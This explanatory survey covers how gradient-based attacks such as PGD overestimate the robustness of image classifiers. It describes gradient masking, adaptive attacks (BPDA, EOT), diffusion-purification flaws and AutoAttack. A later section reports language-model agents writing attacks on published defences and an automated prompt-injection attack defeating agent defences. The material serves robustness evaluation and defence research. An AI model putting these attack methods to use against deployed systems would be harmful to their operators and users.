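# Why gradient-based attacks overestimate the robustness of neural networks, and the search for the causes

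## How attacks are used to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet put the picture in a different class. Researchers have since proposed many defences, which are ways to build or train a classifier to resist such changes. They usually test a defence by attacking the classifier and counting the images it still gets right, but this count is too high if the attack is weaker than it could be.

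### Classifiers and threat models

A classifier takes an image x, which for the computer is a list of numbers, and produces one raw score for each of K classes. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives the usual way to turn logits into probabilities, the softmax function:

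p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities sum to 1 and have the same order as the logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the predicted class, but it moves the largest probability towards 1, so two classifiers can make identical decisions with very different confidence.

What counts as an attack depends on the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most work on images, the attacker's goal is any wrong answer. The attacker can add a perturbation δ to the image, whose size is at most ε under some norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the allowed images form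 a box around the original. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest barely change. The strictest assumption about knowledge is a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, including its parameters and gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They concede that norm-bounded perturbations match real threats poorly, but argue that the definition is precise and that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

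### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every allowed perturbation. Random trials can't reliably measure this because they can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Exact calculation is also hard. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that for norm-bounded perturbations the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

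Evaluators therefore search for adversarial examples. If an attack finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the altered image through it. If the attack finds none, perhaps none exists, or perhaps the attack missed it. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and an attack breaks 400 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 50%, but the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. An attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A stronger attack breaks more images and so gives a lower, tighter bound, but it usually takes more computation, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

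Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while experiments can try only some attacks. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but exact verification is infeasible for most networks of practical size. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more modest check. The evaluator modifies the defended classifier so that it is vulnerable by construction, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack misses the planted weakness, it is too weak to support any claim about the original classifier's robustness. Passing the check is less conclusive than failing it, because an attack can find a planted weakness and still miss a natural one.

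### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks treat the search as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the image, and looks for the allowed perturbation that makes it largest. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss would change with each pixel, and the software that trains networks computes it efficiently. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along the sign of the gradient, which they called the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for repeating the step many times. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the standard white-box test. It runs as follows for an ℓ∞ limit of ε:

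1. Start at a random point inside the box of allowed images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: bring any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the box, and clip it to the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
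6. Restart from a new random point, and count the image as broken if any of the runs breaks it.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

x_new = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives a typical recent set-up: a uniformly random start, 20 steps of size 0.25ε, and three restarts with the worst result kept for each image. Four such steps would carry a pixel from its original value to the edge of the box, so 20 leave the attack a good deal of room to change course.

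PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Each pixel can change by up to ε however much the others change, so the attack does best to use the full ε on every pixel, and a pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves as far as one with a large entry. Small gradients therefore don't in themselves weaken PGD, but a pixel whose gradient entry is exactly zero doesn't move, because zero has no sign.

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* tests PGD on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ε at 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack raised the network's error rate from about 1% to about 71%. A second network, trained on attacked images (adversarial training), had an error rate of 2.8% under the same attack. Doubling the number of steps raised the error only to 2.86%, and adding a random start left it at 2.84%. Carlini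 and colleagues recommend checks like these because, if extra steps still raise the error, the attack has not finished. But all of these runs used variants of one method, and the chapter warns that somebody may later devise a better optimiser.

### One step by hand

A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows when to trust a failed attack. It has two inputs, a and b, and two classes. The correct class has logit 2a and the wrong class has logit b, so the correct class leads by a margin of 2a − b. At the point (0.3, 0.4), the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive, so the classifier is right.

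The attacker can shrink the margin by lowering a or raising b, so the sign rule does both, moving each by the full step. With a step of 0.1, the point becomes (0.2, 0.5) and the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the classifier picks the wrong class and the attack succeeds. With a step of 0.05, the point becomes (0.25, 0.45) and the margin is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

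For this linear classifier, surviving the attack proves that the point is robust to every perturbation of that size. Changing a by one unit changes the margin by 2, and changing b by one unit changes it by 1, wherever the point lies, so no perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by more than 3ε. The margin at this point is 0.2, so the classifier is safe there for every ε below 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that an attacker can lower a linear classifier's margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and one sign step lowers it by exactly that much. The sum grows with the number of inputs, so thousands of changes too small to see can together cause an error. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6% on clean images, they raised the error rate to 99% with ε at 0.25.

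There is no such guarantee for a deep network, because its gradient changes from point to point. A direction that lowers the margin at the start of a step may raise it halfway along. The loss also has many local maxima, points where every small move lowers the loss. PGD can stop at one of them even when the box contains a point with higher loss, which the network may misclassify.

To test how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their search could not exclude isolated peaks with much higher loss. This caveat carries some weight because many runs of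 one method would also agree if they all missed the same peaks.

### The cross-entropy and margin losses

PGD needs a loss to climb, and the usual choice is the one that trained the network. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. Substituting the softmax formula gives

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Differentiating the second term produces the gradient of each logit weighted by its probability, so

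∇CE = −∇z_y + (p_1∇z_1 + … + p_K∇z_K)

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the first term equals −(p_1 + … + p_K)∇z_y. Distributing it over the classes pairs every ∇z_i with a −∇z_y, the pair for the correct class cancels, and what remains is

∇CE = Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), summed over every wrong class i

This is a rearrangement of the gradient in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the paper that introduced the AutoAttack ensemble. Each wrong class contributes the direction that would raise its logit fastest relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. If the correct class has a logit of 2 and two wrong classes have logits of 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the wrong classes' directions get weights of 0.245 and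 0.090. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient tends to be shorter when the classifier is more confident in the right answer.

The margin loss drops the probabilities. It is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit:

M = max z_i − z_y, with the maximum over every wrong class i

Its gradient is ∇(z_m − z_y), where m is the wrong class that currently scores highest, so class m gets a weight of 1 and the other wrong classes get 0. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) considered seven objectives, including one of this form aimed at a chosen target class. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

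With only two classes, PGD takes the same steps whether it uses the margin loss or cross-entropy. In the hand-worked example, the margin loss has gradient (−2, 1). The cross-entropy gradient is this vector times the wrong class's probability, about 0.45, so its signs are the same and so is the step. With three or more classes, the two losses can give different steps.

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, but cross-entropy has no such threshold. If the correct class has probability 0.3 among ten classes, the answer is right when the other nine share the rest evenly and wrong when one of them has 0.4. An attack can therefore raise the cross-entropy without getting any closer to a mistake. Croce and Hein measured the effect of the choice of loss on the same 43 defended models. With the PGD variant that most often did best in their comparison, average robust accuracy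 was 54.84% when the attack maximized cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximized the margin loss.

### Overestimation

Strictly, overestimation is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) defines the same gap in terms of risk (expected loss) and calls it a model's "obscurity" to an attack. A model has high obscurity to an attack when it has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

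Since the true value is usually unknown, papers mostly report overestimation in a second sense, as the difference between a measurement and the lowest value that any attack has reached. This figure can never be larger than the strict one, and it grows whenever someone finds a better attack. For one adversarially trained MNIST classifier, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reported a robust accuracy more than 22 points lower than PGD had given, even with a very large budget for PGD. PGD therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 22 points, but the two results can't show by how much more. Even when two attacks give the same result, both may overestimate robustness, because they may have missed the same examples.

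Uesato and colleagues found that the size of the overestimate varies greatly between defences, which can place a weaker defence above a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, the original style of evaluation gave 75% robust accuracy for a defence called PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell below 10%, while the upper bound for adversarial training stayed at 47%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, another defence fell from 75% to 0%.

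Croce and Hein complain that so many broken defences have been published that nobody can judge a new one without an independent test, which makes it hard for the field to tell good ideas from bad. Researchers make this worse when they try many designs and keep whichever score best against a fixed attack. This selects robust designs, but also designs that just happen to defeat that attack, and the two can't be told apart by their scores.

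## Defences that hide their gradients, and attacks designed for each defence

PGD moves an image in the direction of the gradient, so it can fail against a defence whose gradients don't lead towards adversarial examples, a condition called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who has a better search direction than the raw gradient can find them.

Defensive distillation, an early case, produced networks whose logits lay very far apart, which hindered attacks that used the ordinary loss. Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016 by dividing the logits by a large constant, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recount in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Dividing the logits does not change the networks' decisions, so the networks were just as vulnerable before the division.

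If gradient masking is the main source of overestimation, the cause lies in the defence and may differ from one defence to another. The evaluator then has to study how each defence works and build an attack for it, called an adaptive attack.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave this view its standard form in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use "obfuscated gradients" only for masking caused by a defence's design, not for masking that arises during training. They describe three types.

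Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation that is numerically unstable or has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 doesn't change the string, so the derivative is zero and PGD doesn't move the pixel, even though raising it just above 0.7 would flip the seventh digit.

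Some defences draw random numbers each time they classify an input, which makes their gradients stochastic. One such defence resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pads it randomly to 331 × 331. The gradient computed with one set of random numbers gives a good attack direction for that set, but the next classification uses a different set.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop before classifying, such as repairing the image in many small steps. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 50 steps contributes a factor of 0.8, the product is about 0.00001, and if each contributes 1.2, about 9,000. PGD still works with a small gradient unless rounding turns it into zero or gives it the wrong sign. A huge gradient approximates the loss well only very close to the current image, and a normal step goes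 past that region.

### Substituting and averaging

The remedy for shattered gradients is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the pixels. The attacker leaves the forward pass alone and, on the backward pass only, replaces the troublesome operation with a similar one that has a usable derivative. Many defences put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier and design it so that g(x) is close to x. The natural substitute is then the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and with L as the loss of the ordinary classifier

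gradient of L(g(x)) ≈ gradient of L, taken at the point g(x)

Suppose the two-input classifier from earlier, whose correct class leads by a margin of 2a − b, now rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth as a defence. At the point (0.3, 0.4), its gradient is zero, so PGD doesn't move. An attacker who treats the rounding as the identity when computing the gradient recovers the old gradient, and so lowers a and raises b. If each step is 0.02, the first two don't change the output, because (0.28, 0.42) and (0.26, 0.44) both round to (0.3, 0.4). The third reaches (0.24, 0.46), which rounds to (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the attack succeeds with a change of 0.06 to each input. Without the rounding, it would have needed a change of about 0.067, so the defence hides the gradient but also makes the classifier slightly easier to fool.

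The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

For randomised defences the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. If t is the random transformation, the attacker wants to raise the expected loss, and the gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradient:

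∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))] ≈ (∇L(t_1(x)) + … + ∇L(t_n(x))) / n

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the other 40%. The pixel's value should increase, but a single draw gives the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces this to about 2%, but takes 100 times as much computation.

An attacker can sometimes handle a long loop in a third way, by changing variables. If the loop is meant to move an image onto some set of "natural" images, the attacker can search only within that set. A perfect loop would leave those images unchanged, so the attacker would not need to differentiate through it.

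### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the seventh partly, always within the threat model stated in each defence's own paper.

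| Defence | What it does | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into strings of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring data | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random neurons | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | 0% |
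| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a generator's closest output | 55% |

The rows use different datasets and limits, so they don't rank the defences against each other. Some of the original evaluations were very limited. The paper on activation pruning tested its randomised network with a single gradient step computed from one random draw, and averaging the gradient over ten draws was enough to break the defence. The paper on random resizing called an attack over many draws "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack. Averaging the gradient over draws reduced accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as broken only if the defence misclassified it in all ten trials.

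The attacks on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. The change of variable produced images that the generator could output exactly and that fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unaltered, but the real one's imperfect search changed them. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. Later accounts tend to omit that this success was partial. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, describes all seven defences as circumvented.

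Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training less effective. Its paper reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the two combined, but the new attack cut this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

The other two of the nine defences were adversarial training and a closely related method, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that either paper claimed. Their techniques therefore don't lower every defence's score, which supports the conclusion that the seven defences whose scores fell were masking their gradients.

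### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest a defence is masking its gradients. All five come from comparing attacks whose relative strength is known in advance, and each can miss cases of masking.

- **One-step attacks beat repeated ones.** A repeated attack should do at least as well as a single step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. The comparison shows nothing when both fail alike, as they do if the gradient is zero everywhere.
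- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A black-box attacker can't see the model's gradients and should be at a disadvantage. The paper on thermometer encoding contained this sign: adversarial images made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while its white-box attack left 80%. But a weak black-box attack won't reveal anything. Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks carried over from another network typically succeed less than half the time, and so can rarely refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.
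- **Attacks with no effective limit leave survivors.** With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so on ten equally common classes no classifier can keep more than 10%. A defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40%, and its authors took the downward slope of their curve as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues cut its accuracy at the usual small ε from a reported 57% to under 5%. An attack can pass this check at 0.5 and still miss most of the examples at a small ε.
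- **Random sampling finds examples that gradients miss.** A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, far too many to search at random, so finding nothing is weak evidence of robustness. A hit can also have another explanation. Random perturbations took one generative classifier below 50% on MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues traced this to noise in the defence, which misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.
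- **A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.** The larger box contains the smaller one, so success should climb with ε. With partial masking it does climb, only too slowly, and nobody knows beforehand how steep the curve ought to be.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 researchers were following much of this advice. Almost no defence paper included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by the time of Tramèr and colleagues' study. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for every one. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy.

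One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, masks its gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can change which values are kept and make the output jump. The paper reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with adversarial training and 13.1% without. The evaluation included adversarial images from a separately trained copy of the network, but no black-box attack that queried the defended network itself.

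Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, where the original evaluation had used 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. The gradient at a point describes the flat stretch around it and contains no information about the next jump. This suggested that the average slope over a wider area would be a better guide. At each of 100 steps they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, a total of two million gradients per image. Accuracy fell to 0.16% with adversarial training and to 0% without. The same averaging works on randomised defences, although this defence has no randomness.

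Their attack on a detector called The Odds Are Odd needed more thought, because the original paper had shown no clear warning signs. The detector relies on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial images more than natural ones. For the predicted class y and each other class i, it computes how much class i gains on class y when random noise δ is added to the image, and it rejects the image if the gain is too large:

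gain = E[z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] + (z_y(x) − z_i(x))

The paper reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. Its evaluation even included PGD with averaging over the noise, which did better than plain PGD but still seldom succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two terms separately. The expectation is large when noise tends to push the image into class i, and the bracket after it is large when the classifier is very confident in y without noise. Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise can easily push the image back across, so the expectation is large. PGD raises confidence in the wrong class, which makes the bracket large, and averaging over noise does not reduce it. A successful adversarial image would need ordinary values for both terms.

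They therefore gave PGD a new objective, which was to bring the adversarial image's logits as close as possible to those of a natural image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they averaged the new objective over the noise, detection dropped to 0%, below the detector's rate of false alarms on natural images.

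The same averaging had failed with the old objective and succeeded with the new one. This is the core of their case against reusing a fixed attack, even one designed as an adaptive attack on an earlier defence. If the loss is a poor proxy for success, a perfect optimiser can maximise it without producing an adversarial example, so extra steps and restarts don't help. Running many attacks doesn't help either if the attacks are alike. One paper in the sample had run many attacks on an ensemble of networks, but three of them were close variants of PGD, each limited to ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues built all of their attacks from known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

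### Wrong gradients through diffusion models

A purification defence is designed to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Recent versions use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. DiffPure, one of the first, adds enough random noise to the input to mask a small perturbation, uses the model to remove the noise over many steps, and classifies the result.

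Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a long loop that takes a lot of memory to differentiate through. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to these properties. Treating the purifier as the identity function is a poor way to avoid these problems. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion models alter the structure of clean images, while blurring and JPEG compression change them little.

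Evaluators of diffusion-based purification turned to approximate gradients, and then to exact gradients averaged over many random draws. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended PGD with averaged gradients rather than AutoAttack for these defences. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive evaluations of DiffPure insufficient, and used exact gradients with many draws and many steps.

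But gradients that were supposed to be exact often weren't. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the code behind earlier attacks. To save memory, these programs keep only the intermediate images and recompute each purification step during the backward pass, which gives the right gradient only if the recomputed step matches the original. Kassis and colleagues found five faults:

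1. Some attacks averaged over too few draws, so their gradients were mostly noise.
2. Rounding in a standard software library could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
3. The backward pass did not always reuse the random numbers of the forward pass.
4. Some purifiers compare the image with the original input at every step and steer by the result, and the programs left this route out of the gradient.
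5. One published attack used an approximate gradient in place of the exact one, and had also implemented the approximation incorrectly.

They repaired the faults and repeated the tests on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The old procedure purifies the final adversarial image once and then classifies it. Under that procedure, an earlier evaluation had reported 62.11% robust accuracy for DiffPure, but the corrected gradients reduced this to 48.05% with only ten attack steps.

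The old procedure has its own weakness because purification is random. An image that survives once may fail the next time, and an attacker can often resubmit it. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued for counting an image as broken if any of several purifications fails. With ten purifications per check, DiffHammer's version of the exact-gradient attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 36.91%, and the corrected version reduced it to 17.19%. BPDA, which uses an approximate gradient, reduced it to 32.81%, slightly lower than the attack with the faulty exact gradient, though the two runs also used different attack methods.

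The largest correction was to the results for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. The original evaluation omitted the gradient through this steering, which is the only route from the input to the decision, so the attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 2.73%. Part of the drop comes from stricter counting, since Kassis and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of 128 purifications failed. When they used the majority answer instead, robust accuracy was 25.78%, still 67 points below the reported figure.

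Kassis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree about whether an attack should average over all random draws. Wang and colleagues argue that it should concentrate on the vulnerable draws, because draws that the attacker can't beat add misleading directions to the average. Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make this unnecessary, but their own results are mixed. With corrected gradients and any-failure counting, the selective attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for plain averaging, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference to chance and prefer the majority count, where it shrinks to three images. On a second purifier, the selective attack did clearly worse by the majority count, leaving accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.8% for plain averaging.

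DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy by majority vote even when attacked with correct gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the source of such robustness by giving the attacker the random draws in advance. It concluded that these models evade the attack mostly through randomness and have little ability to remove a perturbation. Kassis and colleagues reduced majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and about 3% with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. Those changes are limited by perceived difference, not by a norm, so the result doesn't measure overestimation under the usual threat model. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0.0% for standard purifiers under this attack and a substantially better result for its own purifier, but it tested only 64 images.

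### Masking that appears in training

In all these cases somebody had added a component that spoiled the gradient. Masking can also arise in a plain network through training alone. TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + β × (largest divergence between the outputs for the clean and the perturbed image)

where the divergence measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and β sets the weight of the second term. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, with identical settings and different random seeds. Some runs went wrong in a way that PGD concealed:

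| Run | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between these networks by PGD would pick the unstable one, which looks four points better but is about ten points worse. Square Attack, a black-box member of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, revealed most of the difference. A black-box attack succeeding more often than a gradient-based one is the second warning sign, and Li and colleagues used it as their test. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

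They trained ten networks for each of several settings. With β at 1, all ten were unstable whatever the batch size (the number of images per training update) or learning rate. With β at 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten were unstable for batches of 128, seven for batches of 256 and none for batches of 512. With β at 6, no setting had more than one unstable network. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability at β = 3, even with small batches.

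Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the attack used in training. The attack pushes the two outputs apart while training pulls them together, and the network can satisfy both objectives by settling where gradient steps no longer change the output much. In the unstable run they followed, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. They also calculated how much further the loss could rise within the allowed box if its slope stayed the same as at the point where the attack stopped. This quantity is near zero when an attack has converged, but it rose sharply in the same epochs. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

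The TRADES result fits the view that the cause lies in the defended model, but it weakens the claim that every case needs its own attack. AutoAttack, a fixed procedure, gave 10.4% without being adapted to TRADES.

### Skill, comparison and automation

The success of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it. Two evaluators may report different figures for the same defence, and a defence will look worse if a more skilled attacker tests it. There is no rule for when to stop trying, so nobody can show that two defences were attacked with equal effort.

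The objection applies to rankings more than to individual results. A successful attack gives a valid upper bound on robustness, however the attacker found it. When Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the groups behind the thirteen defences, all but one replied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked. Evaluators can also combine adaptive and standard attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend keeping the best attack for each image, so adding a poor adaptive attack to a standard set can never raise the measured accuracy. A fixed attack doesn't guarantee a fair ranking either, since PGD put two TRADES networks with the same settings in the wrong order.

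Work on privacy suggests a partial compromise. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that reconstruct training images from a classifier. Researchers had usually tested defences against one fixed attack with published settings. Smith and colleagues replaced that attack's loss and multiplied its learning rate by ten, made the same changes for every model, and kept the worst result for each. On one set of faces, the models leaked between 1.16 and 6.59 times as much as the standard test had shown, with the largest increases among the defences reported to give the most privacy. Using the same variations for every model keeps the comparison even, but it can miss a weakness that only a close study of one defence would reveal.

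Automating the design of attacks would go further, by testing every defence with the same persistence. Tramèr and Carlini ruled this out in 2020, but later helped to build a test of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 tidied-up versions from a teaching course. A language-model agent received the code and had to write an attack, which succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half of the clean figure. The best results were 18 of 24 on the course exercises, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 11 of 51 on the published code, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. In the different setting of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that a language-model agent reads, *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its automated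 attack got through four of the five defences that a fixed attack had barely affected.

The *AutoAdvExBench* agent failed in ways that closely match the 2018 diagnosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a form it could attack and made 22 of those differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and repeated steps on 11. In one failure, the agent had given a non-differentiable operation a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but didn't help the attack. The agent never found a fix when a defence's obfuscated gradients let the attack take steps without getting closer to an adversarial example.

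## Weak search and too little variety: AutoAttack

An attack can also fail when the defence hides nothing. It may miss an adversarial example because its steps are the wrong size, or an evaluator may run several attacks so alike that they all miss the same images. If faults like these cause most overestimation, a better attack that uses the same settings for every network should correct it without anyone studying each defence. In 2020 Croce and Hein published such an attack, AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks. They had found poor evaluations even in papers that tried to follow the published guidelines, and they blamed this on the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence.

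### Faults in plain PGD

Croce and Hein find three faults in the way PGD searches. First, its steps have a fixed size, which doesn't guarantee that it reaches the maximum even on problems where every local maximum is also the global one. Large steps keep overshooting the maximum, and small steps may never reach it. Second, PGD doesn't adapt to the number of steps it is given, so its first 25 steps are the same whether it runs for 25 or 1,000. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and those gave no better result in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Third, PGD doesn't adjust its search according to whether the loss is rising or oscillating.

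Besides weak search, robustness evaluations suffered from the use of cross-entropy, which is often a poor loss, and from too little variety, since most papers relied on PGD alone or on weaker versions of it. AutoAttack therefore combines a new version of PGD, a new loss and two attacks of other kinds.

### Auto-PGD

The new version, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps that explore the whole box of allowed images and halves them when progress slows. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps. For an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it runs as follows:

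1. Set the step size η to 2ε. The box is 2ε wide, so a step of this size takes a pixel to the edge from anywhere inside.
2. Compute an ordinary PGD step, z = Π(x + η · sign(∇L(x))).
3. Mix it with the previous move: x_new = Π(x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_previous)).
4. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At each of a set of checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not risen since then.
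6. After halving η, return to the saved image and continue from there.

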